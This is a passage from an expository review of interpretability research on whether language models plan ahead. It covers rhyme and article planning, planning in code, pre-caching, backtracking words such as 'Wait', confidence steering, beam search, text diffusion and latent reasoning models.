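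The studies disagree about backward planning mainly because they tested it differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering before they regenerated the last word, so only the rest of the second line could favor a rhyme. This test can detect a slight preference, and any preference above chance was enough. In their main comparison, Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model towards the new rhyme. A line such as "She turned and saw the" can end in many sounds, so steering could supply the rhyme whether or not the earlier words had prepared for it. Backward planning therefore had to produce a larger improvement to show up in their test, and a small amount could go undetected.

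The studies also used different steering methods. Maar and colleagues used average activations and chose the layer and token where steering worked best. Hanna and Ameisen had to identify separate features for vowels and consonants, and their search missed some. Weaker steering towards the new rhyme would also make it harder to detect words that prepare for it.

Size explains some of the remaining differences. Hanna and Ameisen found stronger signs of planning in larger models. Maar and colleagues found the same, and also found that training models to follow instructions strengthened these signs. But size doesn't explain which models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B does, while Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B don't, and no one has identified which difference in design or training is responsible.

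Claude 3.5 Haiku is still the clearest case of a model choosing a particular word before a line and writing towards it. Anthropic used its own closed model and tools, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment directly. Gemma 3 27B would be the obvious open model for a comparable test, because it uses information from the line break and the wording of its lines favors the rhymes they end with. Experiments so far haven't shown whether its representation at the line break contains a chosen word that shapes the whole line, or mainly a rhyme sound that the model uses near the end.

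## Planning in other kinds of text, and why training produces it

Even in text that doesn't rhyme, many English sentences contain a word whose form depends on a later one. "Lawyer" takes "a" and "accountant" takes "an", so a model that chooses the article before the profession will sometimes choose the wrong article. The reply "A waterproof coat" raised the same question of whether the model chose the article or the coat first.

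### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen 3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and recorded the next token. The right article was "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105, so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore measured recall for each article, which is how often a model chose it when it was right.

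| Qwen 3 model | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | Above 0.8 | 0, because they always wrote "a" |
| 4 and 8 billion | Above 0.8 | In between, rising with size |
| 14 billion | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 |

In a similar test, the small models continued the prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "are 1 dog". They got the number right but the verb wrong, so their problem was not simply a lack of knowledge.

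In the attribution graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at "is", the last word of the prompt. They strengthened other features that made the model write "an". Hanna and Ameisen then changed these planning features in all five models:

- Where a model had chosen the right article, they set the features to zero. This made "an" less likely.
- Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they made the features five times as strong. This made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

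Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". The model seems to use "a" by default and to need the planning features to produce "an" instead. The two middle-sized models have the same mechanism, but it often fails to activate. When they got "an" wrong, far fewer planning features were active than when they got it right.

Most of the effect of the "accountant" features on the logit of "an" goes through the features for saying "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features raise it directly by strengthening them while holding the model's other features fixed. The change then hurt the prediction of "an" as often as it helped.

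Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" like one long word. This is much less likely for "there is 1 dog left", where the results were similar. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" when it was right, and changing the features for the number changed the probability of "is".

The mechanism works better in some languages than in others. In Spanish, no model chose "la" more than about 60% of the time when "la" was correct, and changing the planning features had little effect because few were active. Chinese places a counting word before a noun, and the right one depends on the noun. In a test with ten Chinese sentences, replacing one noun's features with another's produced the expected counting word in up to 52% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan task by task rather than acquiring one general planning mechanism.

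### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the same choice between "a" and "an" in answers to questions. They used 20 nouns, half of which take "an", and wrote several questions for each. Near the end of a question about an eye, for example, they added a steering vector for "heart". In all 23 models, this kind of steering made "an" less common and "a" more common, but it produced the new noun less often than a question about that noun did.

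This doesn't show whether the model chose the noun or the article first. The steering vector comes from questions whose answers differ in both, so it may promote "a" as well as "heart". A model could write "a" because of the vector and then pick a noun that fits.

A small experiment on Gemma 3 27B separates these possibilities better. When asked how many keys are left after someone with 7 keys loses 4, the model normally answers "Now there are 3". Steering it towards 1 made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers inserted "is" into the reply without steering, the model never continued with "1". So the steering changed the number as well as the verb.

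However, this question was unusual. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time. There seem to have been ten such questions, so this one could account for nearly all of that average. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb in 52.8% of samples but never changed the number. These results are weak evidence that the model chooses the answer before the verb, and Hanna and Ameisen's experiments are more convincing.

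### Planning in code

Code has many dependencies of this kind, because an early choice often makes sense only if a particular piece of code follows. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, examined 60 short Python tasks that Gemma 2 2B could solve. They counted the model as planning if it had a feature that promoted a later token, and if suppressing that feature early did all of the following:

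- It changed the next token.
- It changed at least one token between that one and the later token.
- It removed the later token from the program.

They left out cases where the later token was already in the prompt or where suppression produced nonsense. By these criteria, the model planned on 13 tasks and improvised on 11. The other 36 received neither label. (On the carrot couplet, the same method found only improvisation.)

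One task was to sort a list by the second value in each entry, which is position 1 in Python because counting starts at 0. The model wrote "sorted(marks", then a comma and an instruction to sort by position 1. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. The resulting program didn't specify position 1 and failed its test. They conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was preparing to write "1".

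These criteria can produce false positives, because one changed token can change the whole program after it. Another task was to find the *n*-th tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues traced a plan for the "2" in this formula back to the first layer at the word "find". But "find" comes before "tetrahedral" in the instructions, and the causal mask keeps information about later words out of that position. The feature at "find" therefore can't be a plan specifically for this formula, even if it later helps to produce the "2".

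### How far ahead the preparation reaches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much the activations on a prompt reveal about tokens the model writes later. They compressed each set of activations into one of a limited number of codes, then calculated the mutual information between two codes A and B:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

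Suppose each code has two equally common values. If the two codes always match, the mutual information is log 2, or one bit. If they are unrelated, every pair has a probability of 0.25, each logarithm is log 1, and the mutual information is zero.

The researchers trained small transformers, with the same design as the smallest GPT-3 model, on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar. The mutual information between the prompt's activations and the tokens that followed was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later.

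In the other task, the prompt listed the connections in a network of points, and the model had to write a path from the start to the goal. The mutual information stayed high for later points, and on short paths it was higher for the second point after the start than for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may be working backwards from the goal, as a person might.

Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy. When a model solved a puzzle, the researchers compared how much its activations on the prompt revealed about the correct path it didn't write with how much they revealed about the decoy. Some of the models were trained to predict several tokens at once instead of just the next one.

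| Puzzle | Training | Unused correct path ÷ decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short paths | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long paths | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long paths | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the models kept more information about a correct path they didn't use than about a wrong one. But mutual information, like a probe, doesn't show whether the model used the information. A network that marked every point connected to the goal would also get a ratio above 1, even if it never compared the two correct paths.

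In the ordinary text that Ma and Rui used as a control for their couplets, probe accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies.

Models therefore don't seem to plan most of their exact words eight tokens in advance. But the probes could miss a plan that isn't tied to a specific token position. If a model has planned to recommend a coat for Biscuit but hasn't planned the wording, "coat" might be the third token of the reply or the ninth, so a probe trained to predict exactly eight tokens ahead would probably miss it.

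### Concepts that never reach the page

A model can also use a concept internally without writing it, as Claude did with "spider" in the question about the number of legs. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers tried swaps like the one from "spider" to "ant" on 50 questions with one unspoken step. The answer changed as intended in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

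The direction for "spider" might have contained some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would not be evidence of an intermediate step. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has calculated "8".

The model never writes "spider", so it isn't a planned word, but the same technique also works on planned words. In one couplet, replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" at the start of the line changed the line's ending from "the coming fight" to "the morning light".

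The researchers compare the concepts that the Jacobian lens finds to a global workspace, which in one theory of the human mind is a small store of information that many mental processes can use at once. To find out what Claude needs these concepts for, they removed the ten most active ones at every token, across a band of layers. They kept words that Claude was likely to write next, so that they wouldn't just be deleting its output.

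Even the strongest version of this treatment barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, or finding an answer in a passage. It reduced accuracy to almost zero on questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. It also made Sonnet 4.5 perform well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarizing, writing sonnets and decoding a simple cipher.

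A more precise experiment used passages in Spanish. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" and asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must also represent the language in some other way that the swap didn't change.

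Line breaks gave a similar result. When asked how long a passage's lines were, the model answered 46, and a swap changed the answer to 65. When the model continued the passage, the lens showed no numbers, and the same swap didn't move the line break. The lens can therefore miss information that a model uses to prepare for something later in the text.

Anthropic's outside reviewer warned that removing an inexact direction also disturbs other information. This matters most for the broad treatment, which removed ten directions at every token. The tasks it did not harm mostly have short answers or a few options, while many of the tasks it did harm require longer, more exact writing, which any disturbance might damage. The Spanish experiment is better evidence because the same swap changed one use of the information and left another intact.

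### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training scores a model on its prediction of the next token, so it isn't obvious why the model would calculate anything for later ones. Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two possible reasons:

- In pre-caching, the model calculates something that doesn't help with the next token because it will help with a later one.
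- With breadcrumbs, the model calculates something for the next token that also turns out to be useful later.

Pre-caching is possible because attention connects the positions. Training adds up the penalties at all positions, L = L₁ + … + Lₙ, and changes the weights to reduce the total. The activations at position t affect the penalty there and at every later position, so the training signal they receive is:

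∂L/∂hₜ = Σ ∂Lₛ/∂hₜ, for all s ≥ t

Here hₜ stands for the activations at position t, and Lₛ for the penalty at position s. Suppose that calculating "dog" at the word "him" raises the penalty for the next prediction by 0.01 but lowers the penalty for "coat" in the reply by 0.30. The total penalty falls by 0.29, so training favors the calculation.

Wu, Morris and Levine tested this with myopic training, which keeps only the term where s = t. Later positions can still read the earlier activations, but the penalties at those later positions no longer affect how the model calculates the activations. In the example, only the 0.01 would count, so training would discourage the calculation. Myopic training should make a model's predictions clearly worse if it relies on pre-caching, but should change little if it relies on breadcrumbs.

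Models trained on an artificial task designed to reward early calculation showed clear evidence of pre-caching. On ordinary language, the results pointed more towards breadcrumbs, although larger models did more pre-caching.

The "accountant" features look like breadcrumbs, because they help the model choose "an" and also the word after it. A rhyme stored at a line break is a better candidate for pre-caching, since the first word of a line seldom depends on the last. But nobody has repeated the rhyme experiments on a model with myopic training, so this is a guess.

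### What the correct prefix hides

Next-token training also rewards some planning directly. In Hanna and Ameisen's examples, 23% of the articles were "an". A model that always gave "an" a 23% probability would have an average penalty of about 0.54 per article, while one that always anticipated the noun could get close to zero. But such choices make up only a small part of ordinary text. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan only after simpler ways of reducing the penalty run out, which would explain why larger models plan more.

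Teacher forcing weakens this incentive, as Bachmann and Nagarajan argued. Suppose the training text contains "an accountant" and the model gives "an" a low probability. The model is penalized for that token, but it then predicts the next word from the correct "an" in the text. It therefore never has to continue from its own bad choice during training, but it does when it generates text.

In their path puzzle, this left models unable to choose the first step. Writing the path in reverse avoids the problem, since only one connection leads back from each point. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token, and these did better, solving 92% of short puzzles and 60% of long ones, so teacher forcing doesn't always prevent a model from learning to look ahead. Training models to predict several tokens at once raised accuracy on long puzzles to 85%. It had less effect on the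 measures of planning, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for either method.

In reinforcement learning on whole answers, the model continues from its own tokens rather than from a correct prefix. The reward depends on the finished answer, so an early choice that leads to a dead end can lower the reward. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may increase the pressure to plan, but they didn't test it.

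Comparisons of models before and after further training give mixed results. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained to follow instructions. Nainani and colleagues ran the version of Gemma 2 2B without this training on the same 24 tasks. It solved all 11 in the improvising group but only 7 of 13 in the planning group. In one failure, it appeared to plan towards two different formulas, and suppressing the wrong one produced the correct program. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the further training improves planning that is already there.

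Hanna and Ameisen found that the models without instruction training were slightly better at choosing "an", while those with it were much better at choosing "is". They attribute this to the training material, since instruction training includes a lot of maths. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could even reduce the need for hidden planning, because a model that learns to write out its working can put the plan in the text.

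### The constant-computation objection

A transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, however difficult the choice. Kambhampati and colleagues (2024, quoted in Maar and colleagues) argue that a system taking constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". If they are right, a transformer couldn't be planning either.

Maar and colleagues reply that some planning is easy. People can plan only to a limited extent but still prepare words before they say them, and fairly simple programs have written rhyming verse. A model can settle on "rabbit" and write towards it without searching through every possible line.

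A fixed number of layers can also perform several steps in order. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tracked Claude Opus 4.5 as it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps. The intermediate value 21 became the lens's top result about 70% of the way through the network. The next, 42, became the top result about 8% of the network's depth later, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the model depended on these values at the same depths.

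The objection does apply to longer calculations. The program that shopped for Biscuit had two options for each of three items, which makes 8 combinations. With 20 items there would be 1,048,576. A search that tries them one after another needs more steps as the list grows, while a forward pass always has the same number of layers. The network might use a shortcut, but it can't search indefinitely before choosing a token.

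The limit applies to one token, however, and a 500-token answer takes about 500 forward passes. Each pass can build on the results of earlier ones, especially results the model has written down. When Anthropic's researchers removed the workspace concepts from Sonnet 4.5, its scores on school maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it had to answer immediately.

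## Backtracking in written reasoning

The steps a model writes can also be wrong. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length before the answer, often follow a step with words such as "Wait, that's wrong" and then try again. Unlike the shopping program, which took the $20 coat back out of the basket, a language model leaves the rejected step in the context and adds more text after it.

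### What happens after "Wait"

Suppose a user asks a model to split the cost of three $14 dog coats and an $8 pair of boots between two people. The model writes:

| Step | Text added | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three coats cost $32. | Wrong: 3 × 14 = 42 |
| 2 | With the boots, that makes $40. | Correct addition, but it starts from the wrong number |
| 3 | Wait, that's wrong. | No arithmetic |
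| 4 | 3 × 14 = 42, so the total is $50. | Correct |
| 5 | Each person pays $25. | Correct, if the model uses $50 |

Step 3 changes the context without correcting the error itself, which makes a new calculation a more likely continuation than dividing $40 by two. The model can then recalculate the total from the prices, which are still in the user's message.

By step 5, the context contains two totals. As with the rejected umbrella earlier, the cached keys and values for "$40" stay the same, so only later positions can encode that $40 was a mistake.

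Suppose an attention head in step 5 retrieves the total, with a score of 3 for "$40" and 5 for "$50". If all other tokens have negligible weight, softmax gives "$40" a weight of 0.12 and "$50" a weight of 0.88. Before step 4, "$40" would have had nearly all the weight. The correction adds a better match, but the old total can still have some influence. If the scores were reversed, the model might write "$20" despite having corrected the total.

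*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether abandoned attempts affect what a model writes next. The researchers took 240 workings that had ended in a wrong answer to a competition maths problem, 80 from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked where the failed attempts began. The researchers then cut off each working after a failed attempt and had the model that wrote it finish it eight times. They repeated this with the failed attempt deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

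| Model | Failed attempt | Kept | Summarized | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | First | 20.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Last | 9.7 | 22.6 | 23.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | First | 28.1 | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last | 16.5 | 25.2 | 27.3 |

Deleting the attempt from the context raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. For DeepSeek R1, replacing the attempt with a summary helped almost as much as deleting it, which suggests that the full text does more harm than the information that the attempt failed. All of these runs had gone wrong, however, and abandoned attempts may do less harm in a typical run.

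### Where the word comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of open models and found that it usually came from the training text. In early 2025, DeepSeek had reported that "wait" became much more frequent as it trained its R1-Zero model with reinforcement learning, and many people took this as a sign that the model had discovered how to rethink its work.

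In 18 cases studied, developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on a maths test rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the cases the model still used the word fewer than 0.05 times per thousand tokens. OLMo 3, whose developers released every training stage, used the word 0.04 times per thousand tokens before a middle stage of training that included examples of written reasoning, and 4.03 times after it. Reinforcement learning then raised this to about 12.7.

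Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "wait" from a model's reasoning. Kou and colleagues trained a small model to write "Wait" using 512 workings that contained the word many times, then applied reinforcement learning. The model stopped using the word completely, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A model can therefore get much better at maths without writing "wait", although it might still reconsider a step in other words or without writing anything to show it.

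To find out whether "wait" responds to mistakes, the team gave OLMo 3 partial solutions and inserted an arithmetic error into a copy of each. They then checked whether the word appeared within the next two sentences:

| Stage of OLMo 3 | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The word is therefore not just a habit, because an error makes it much more likely. But it also often appears when nothing is wrong. Suppose one step in ten contains an error. In 1,000 steps, "wait" would follow about 74 of the 100 wrong steps and 229 of the 900 correct ones, so three-quarters of its appearances would come after correct steps. (Whether the model can then find and fix the error is a separate question.)

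The first word of a model's written reasoning can make backtracking more likely. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of direct reasoning and reasoning with backtracking. Starting the reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to backtracking and a much longer response to the same question. The model may backtrack partly because its first word matches a style of writing in which people or other models often backtracked.

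### A signal in the sentence before

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for activations that lead to backtracking. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the base model, with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it by further training. Their method had three steps:

1. The reasoning model wrote 300 workings, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked.
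2. The researchers ran these texts through both models and recorded activations in layer 10, between 8 and 13 tokens before each backtrack. This is usually near the start of the previous sentence.
3. For each model, they made a steering vector from the difference between the average of these activations and the average over all the positions they had sampled.

They then added each vector to each model's activations and counted how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm".

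| Source of the vector | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. So the base model already represents something that the reasoning model uses to trigger backtracking. Further training seems to have connected this representation to a new behavior. Ward and colleagues don't know what this direction represents in the base model.

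The researchers found that the base model's vector doesn't directly raise the logits of words like "wait", which suggests that it doesn't work simply by making those words more likely. It also had a much larger effect than random noise or vectors for other kinds of sentence, such as deductions. Noise did have some effect, though, so just disturbing the network can produce a few extra "waits".

This direction is only part of the mechanism. It is active in much of the text, including places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. It also worked only at moderate or high strength, perhaps because the network normally combines it with other signals. The study tested a single reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. The activations came from before the backtrack, but that doesn't prove that backtracking was already determined at that point. The direction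 could represent doubt, or a kind of sentence that often precedes a correction.

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) also found more than one influence. Some of the features they identified just before "wait" make the word more likely, and others make it less likely. Changing these features could lead the model to start again, recall earlier knowledge, express uncertainty or check its work.

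### Confidence and the decision to stop

Models often backtrack from an answer and then reach the same one again. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied about 3,000 runs from each of three 32-billion-parameter models on maths, science and general knowledge questions. They counted every sentence in which a model reached an answer and could plausibly have stopped.

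| Model | Runs with only one distinct answer | Average times the model proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 87.6% | 4.7 |

The single answer wasn't always correct. The researchers also left out runs that reached the length limit without a final answer, and those may have contained more backtracking.

A backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" followed at least half of the earlier proposals, but at most about 2% of the final ones. To find out what changes, Cheng and colleagues added a sentence after each proposal asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then took the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings as a confidence direction.

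Adding this direction at the end of a proposal lowered the probability of a backtracking word as the next token by 0.22 to 0.34, depending on the model. Subtracting it raised the probability by 0.36 to 0.42. Replacing the proposal with a more confidently worded sentence had much less effect, so the model's hidden state influenced backtracking more than the confidence of the wording did.

The researchers then kept steering while the models continued writing from an earlier proposal. On average across the three models, adding confidence shortened the rest of the reasoning by 1,323 tokens and removed about four proposals. Subtracting confidence lengthened it by 2,511 tokens and added nearly five proposals. Accuracy changed little in either case.

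Adding confidence from the beginning was riskier. A weak version shortened responses by 8% to 20%, but Olmo's accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a difficult American maths competition, fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens raised accuracy to 79.2%. Doubt early in the working may therefore be more useful than doubt after an answer.

Like other steering experiments, these don't show that the models normally rely on this direction to the same extent. Cheng and colleagues also built a direction from the difference between final and earlier proposals. It changed backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did but hardly changed the confidence ratings, and the two directions were almost unrelated. Models can also stop without being confident. Some runs ended with a remark that the model had already spent a lot of time on the problem and would go with its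 current answer.

### Search or repetition?

When a model backtracks, it may be searching, dropping one approach to try another, or it may return to the same result. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often backtracking changes an answer. They collected 3,427 workings from each of eight reasoning models on maths problems and compared each proposed answer with the one before it. More than 90% of the time, the model repeated its previous answer, whether right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% of the later answers corrected a wrong one.

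The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Checking an answer with a second method can be useful. For example, a model that calculates 3 × 14 could catch a mistake by adding 14 + 14 + 14. But the models did more of this checking on easy problems than on hard ones, where it should be more useful.

These figures leave out any search before the first answer, when there is nothing yet to repeat. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly distinguishes two uses of "wait". Some come before a sharp rise in the probability of the answer, often as the model explores an alternative, and others come after it, often as the model checks or restates its work. In an example from *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026), the model's working contained "Wait" four times. The first,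 at token 54, led the model to find that it had misread the question. The last, at token 1,273, led it to question a step it had already confirmed, adding about 700 tokens.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found this pattern in a much larger sample in *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026). They had Qwen3-8B solve 60 AIME problems 100 times each, then score every line of the 6,000 workings for how strongly it backtracked. Consecutive backtracks belong to the same burst if they start no more than 500 words apart. For example, if a working backtracks at words 1,000, 1,300, 1,700 and 4,000, the first three form a burst and the last is isolated.

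For the 2024 problems, backtracks of at least moderate strength were distributed as follows:

| Measure | Correct runs | Wrong runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one | 93–96% | More than 99% |
| Typical position of the first | About word 2,000 | About word 3,000 |
| Bursts of two or more, per run | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 |
| Share of lines that backtrack in the last twentieth of the run | 4–5% | 21–25% |

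Nearly all runs backtracked, so knowing that a run backtracked barely helps predict whether its answer will be right. Correct runs tended to backtrack earlier and then less often, while wrong runs kept backtracking until the end. The wrong runs were longer, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the last row compares the same relative point in each run. The 2025 problems showed the same pattern, as did 11 other combinations of models and tests.

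But hard problems could cause both late backtracking and wrong answers. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that a small Qwen model was right 14% of the time when it changed its approach partway through a maths problem, compared with 33% otherwise. After they accounted for differences between problems, the gap shrank from 19 points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that the change did harm, because the model may also be more likely to change its approach when a run is already going badly.

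Feng and colleagues controlled for question difficulty by comparing 16 answers to the same question. For all ten models they tested, answers with a larger share of abandoned steps were more often wrong. They also generated 64 answers to each 2025 AIME problem and picked the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, which was 5 to 13 points more accurate than picking at random.

Searching can also lead a model away from the right answer. In tests described in *ARBOR* (2026), between a sixth and a third of failed attempts contained a correct solution, but most of these then continued to a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. The study also found cases of models rederiving steps they had established tens of steps earlier.

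On maths problems, most backtracking after a first answer is therefore checking or repetition, and search is more likely before it. The balance may differ for other tasks. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* found that backtracking improved results on arithmetic with altered rules but worsened them on factual questions. This may be because a model can check a calculation by redoing it, but can't get a fact it never learned by rereading its own text.

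### Forcing a model to write "Wait"

Researchers can make a model keep reasoning by deleting the marker that ends its reasoning and adding the word "Wait". According to Feng and colleagues, a method called s1 popularized this in early 2025 and improved results on reasoning tests. Later results have been mixed.

In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), repeated restarts with "Wait" lengthened the written reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, but its accuracy on AIME problems fell with every round. The study suggests that the extra "Wait" may lead a model that already checks its work to doubt and replace useful results. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also prevented models from stopping early unless they were sufficiently certain of an answer. This made little difference to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model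 and sometimes lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter one.

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tested adding "Wait" to the responses of a model that had learned to stop early. During reinforcement learning, they had cut off its responses at about 4,000 tokens. Even when later allowed 64,000, it seldom used many more than 4,000, and it scored about 30 points lower on AIME problems than it had before this training. Adding "Wait" up to four times made it write roughly 2,600 more tokens. Its accuracy didn't change on AIME problems, but rose by 2.7 points on graduate-level science questions and 5.0 on programming. The training had therefore affected more than the length of the model's responses.

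D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found the clearest improvement when they had small models answer a second time after the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on maths problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Across 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. On cryptic crosswords, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. The prompt also asks for step-by-step reasoning, so the word "Wait" may not have caused the improvement.

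Differences between the models could explain some of the disagreement. The small models in the last experiment rarely backtracked on their own, so a prompt to backtrack may have helped them more than it would help models that already do so often. No study has compared all these models with the same method.

### Generators that can change earlier text

Some other ways of generating text allow earlier content to change before the output is final:

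| Method | What can change | When it becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoregressive generation | Nothing already written | As soon as the system picks each token |
| Beam search | Which of several partial texts survive | At the end of the search |
| Text diffusion | Any token in the current block | When the block is finished |
| Repeated hidden-state processing | The leading answer | When the model outputs it |

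Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, extends each of them and drops the least likely. In the earlier example that began "Biscuit hates", a beam search that keeps two texts would work like this:

1. It keeps both possible next words, "the" (0.6) and "baths" (0.4).
2. It calculates the probability of every two-token continuation.
3. It keeps "baths" with a full stop (0.36) and "the rain" (0.30), and drops "the vet", "the cold" and "baths and".

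The search can therefore end with "Biscuit hates baths.", even though "the" was the more likely first word. The context of each surviving text contains nothing from the dropped texts. In this respect, the search resembles classical backtracking more than "Wait" does. But the software drops a text because it is improbable, not because anything has found a mistake in it. Within each surviving text, the model still only adds tokens at the end.

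A text diffusion model can rewrite individual words. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe a model that Google DeepMind built from one of its Gemma 4 models. It generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases:

1. The software fills a canvas with random tokens.
2. The network processes the prompt and the whole canvas, and calculates probabilities for every position. Each position in the canvas can use information from later positions as well as earlier ones.
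3. The software keeps the tokens with fairly certain predictions and replaces the rest with random tokens. It also passes a summary of the probabilities to the next round.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, usually 12 to 16 times in total, and then makes the canvas final.

In one test, the prompt asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. In the fourth round, the leading answer was 9. Over the next three rounds, the model filled in the square roots of the two limits and changed the answer to 8. (The squares run from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784. Counting 400 itself would give 9.) The finished text shows no sign of the earlier answer, whereas an autoregressive model that had written "9" first could only have added a correction afterwards.

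Sometimes the model doesn't correct itself this way and instead locks in an early answer, and the words around it, before the reasoning is complete. This is common when a correction would shift the text that follows. Changing "9" to "12", for example, adds a digit and moves everything after it by one position. But lock-in also happens when a correction wouldn't shift any text. Engels and colleagues suggest that the model can correct an answer only while it is still uncertain enough about that part of the text.

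In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In successful runs, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold" in the answer. In other runs, "Gold" remained the second or third most likely token and never replaced the digit.

DiffusionGemma can't revise a finished canvas. To write more than 256 tokens, it adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new one, so a mistake in an earlier canvas stays in the context, as it would in an ordinary language model.

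A model can also change its leading answer before it writes anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) examined Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly. Its final layers can turn the activations from any round into next-token probabilities, so the researchers could track its leading answer over 30 rounds on 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

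A case counted as a switch if one answer led for at least three rounds in a row and a different one later did the same and became the final answer. When asked how to classify starfish, for instance, the model first favored "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". Switches occurred in 32% of cases, and 52% of the switches ended on the correct answer. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question.

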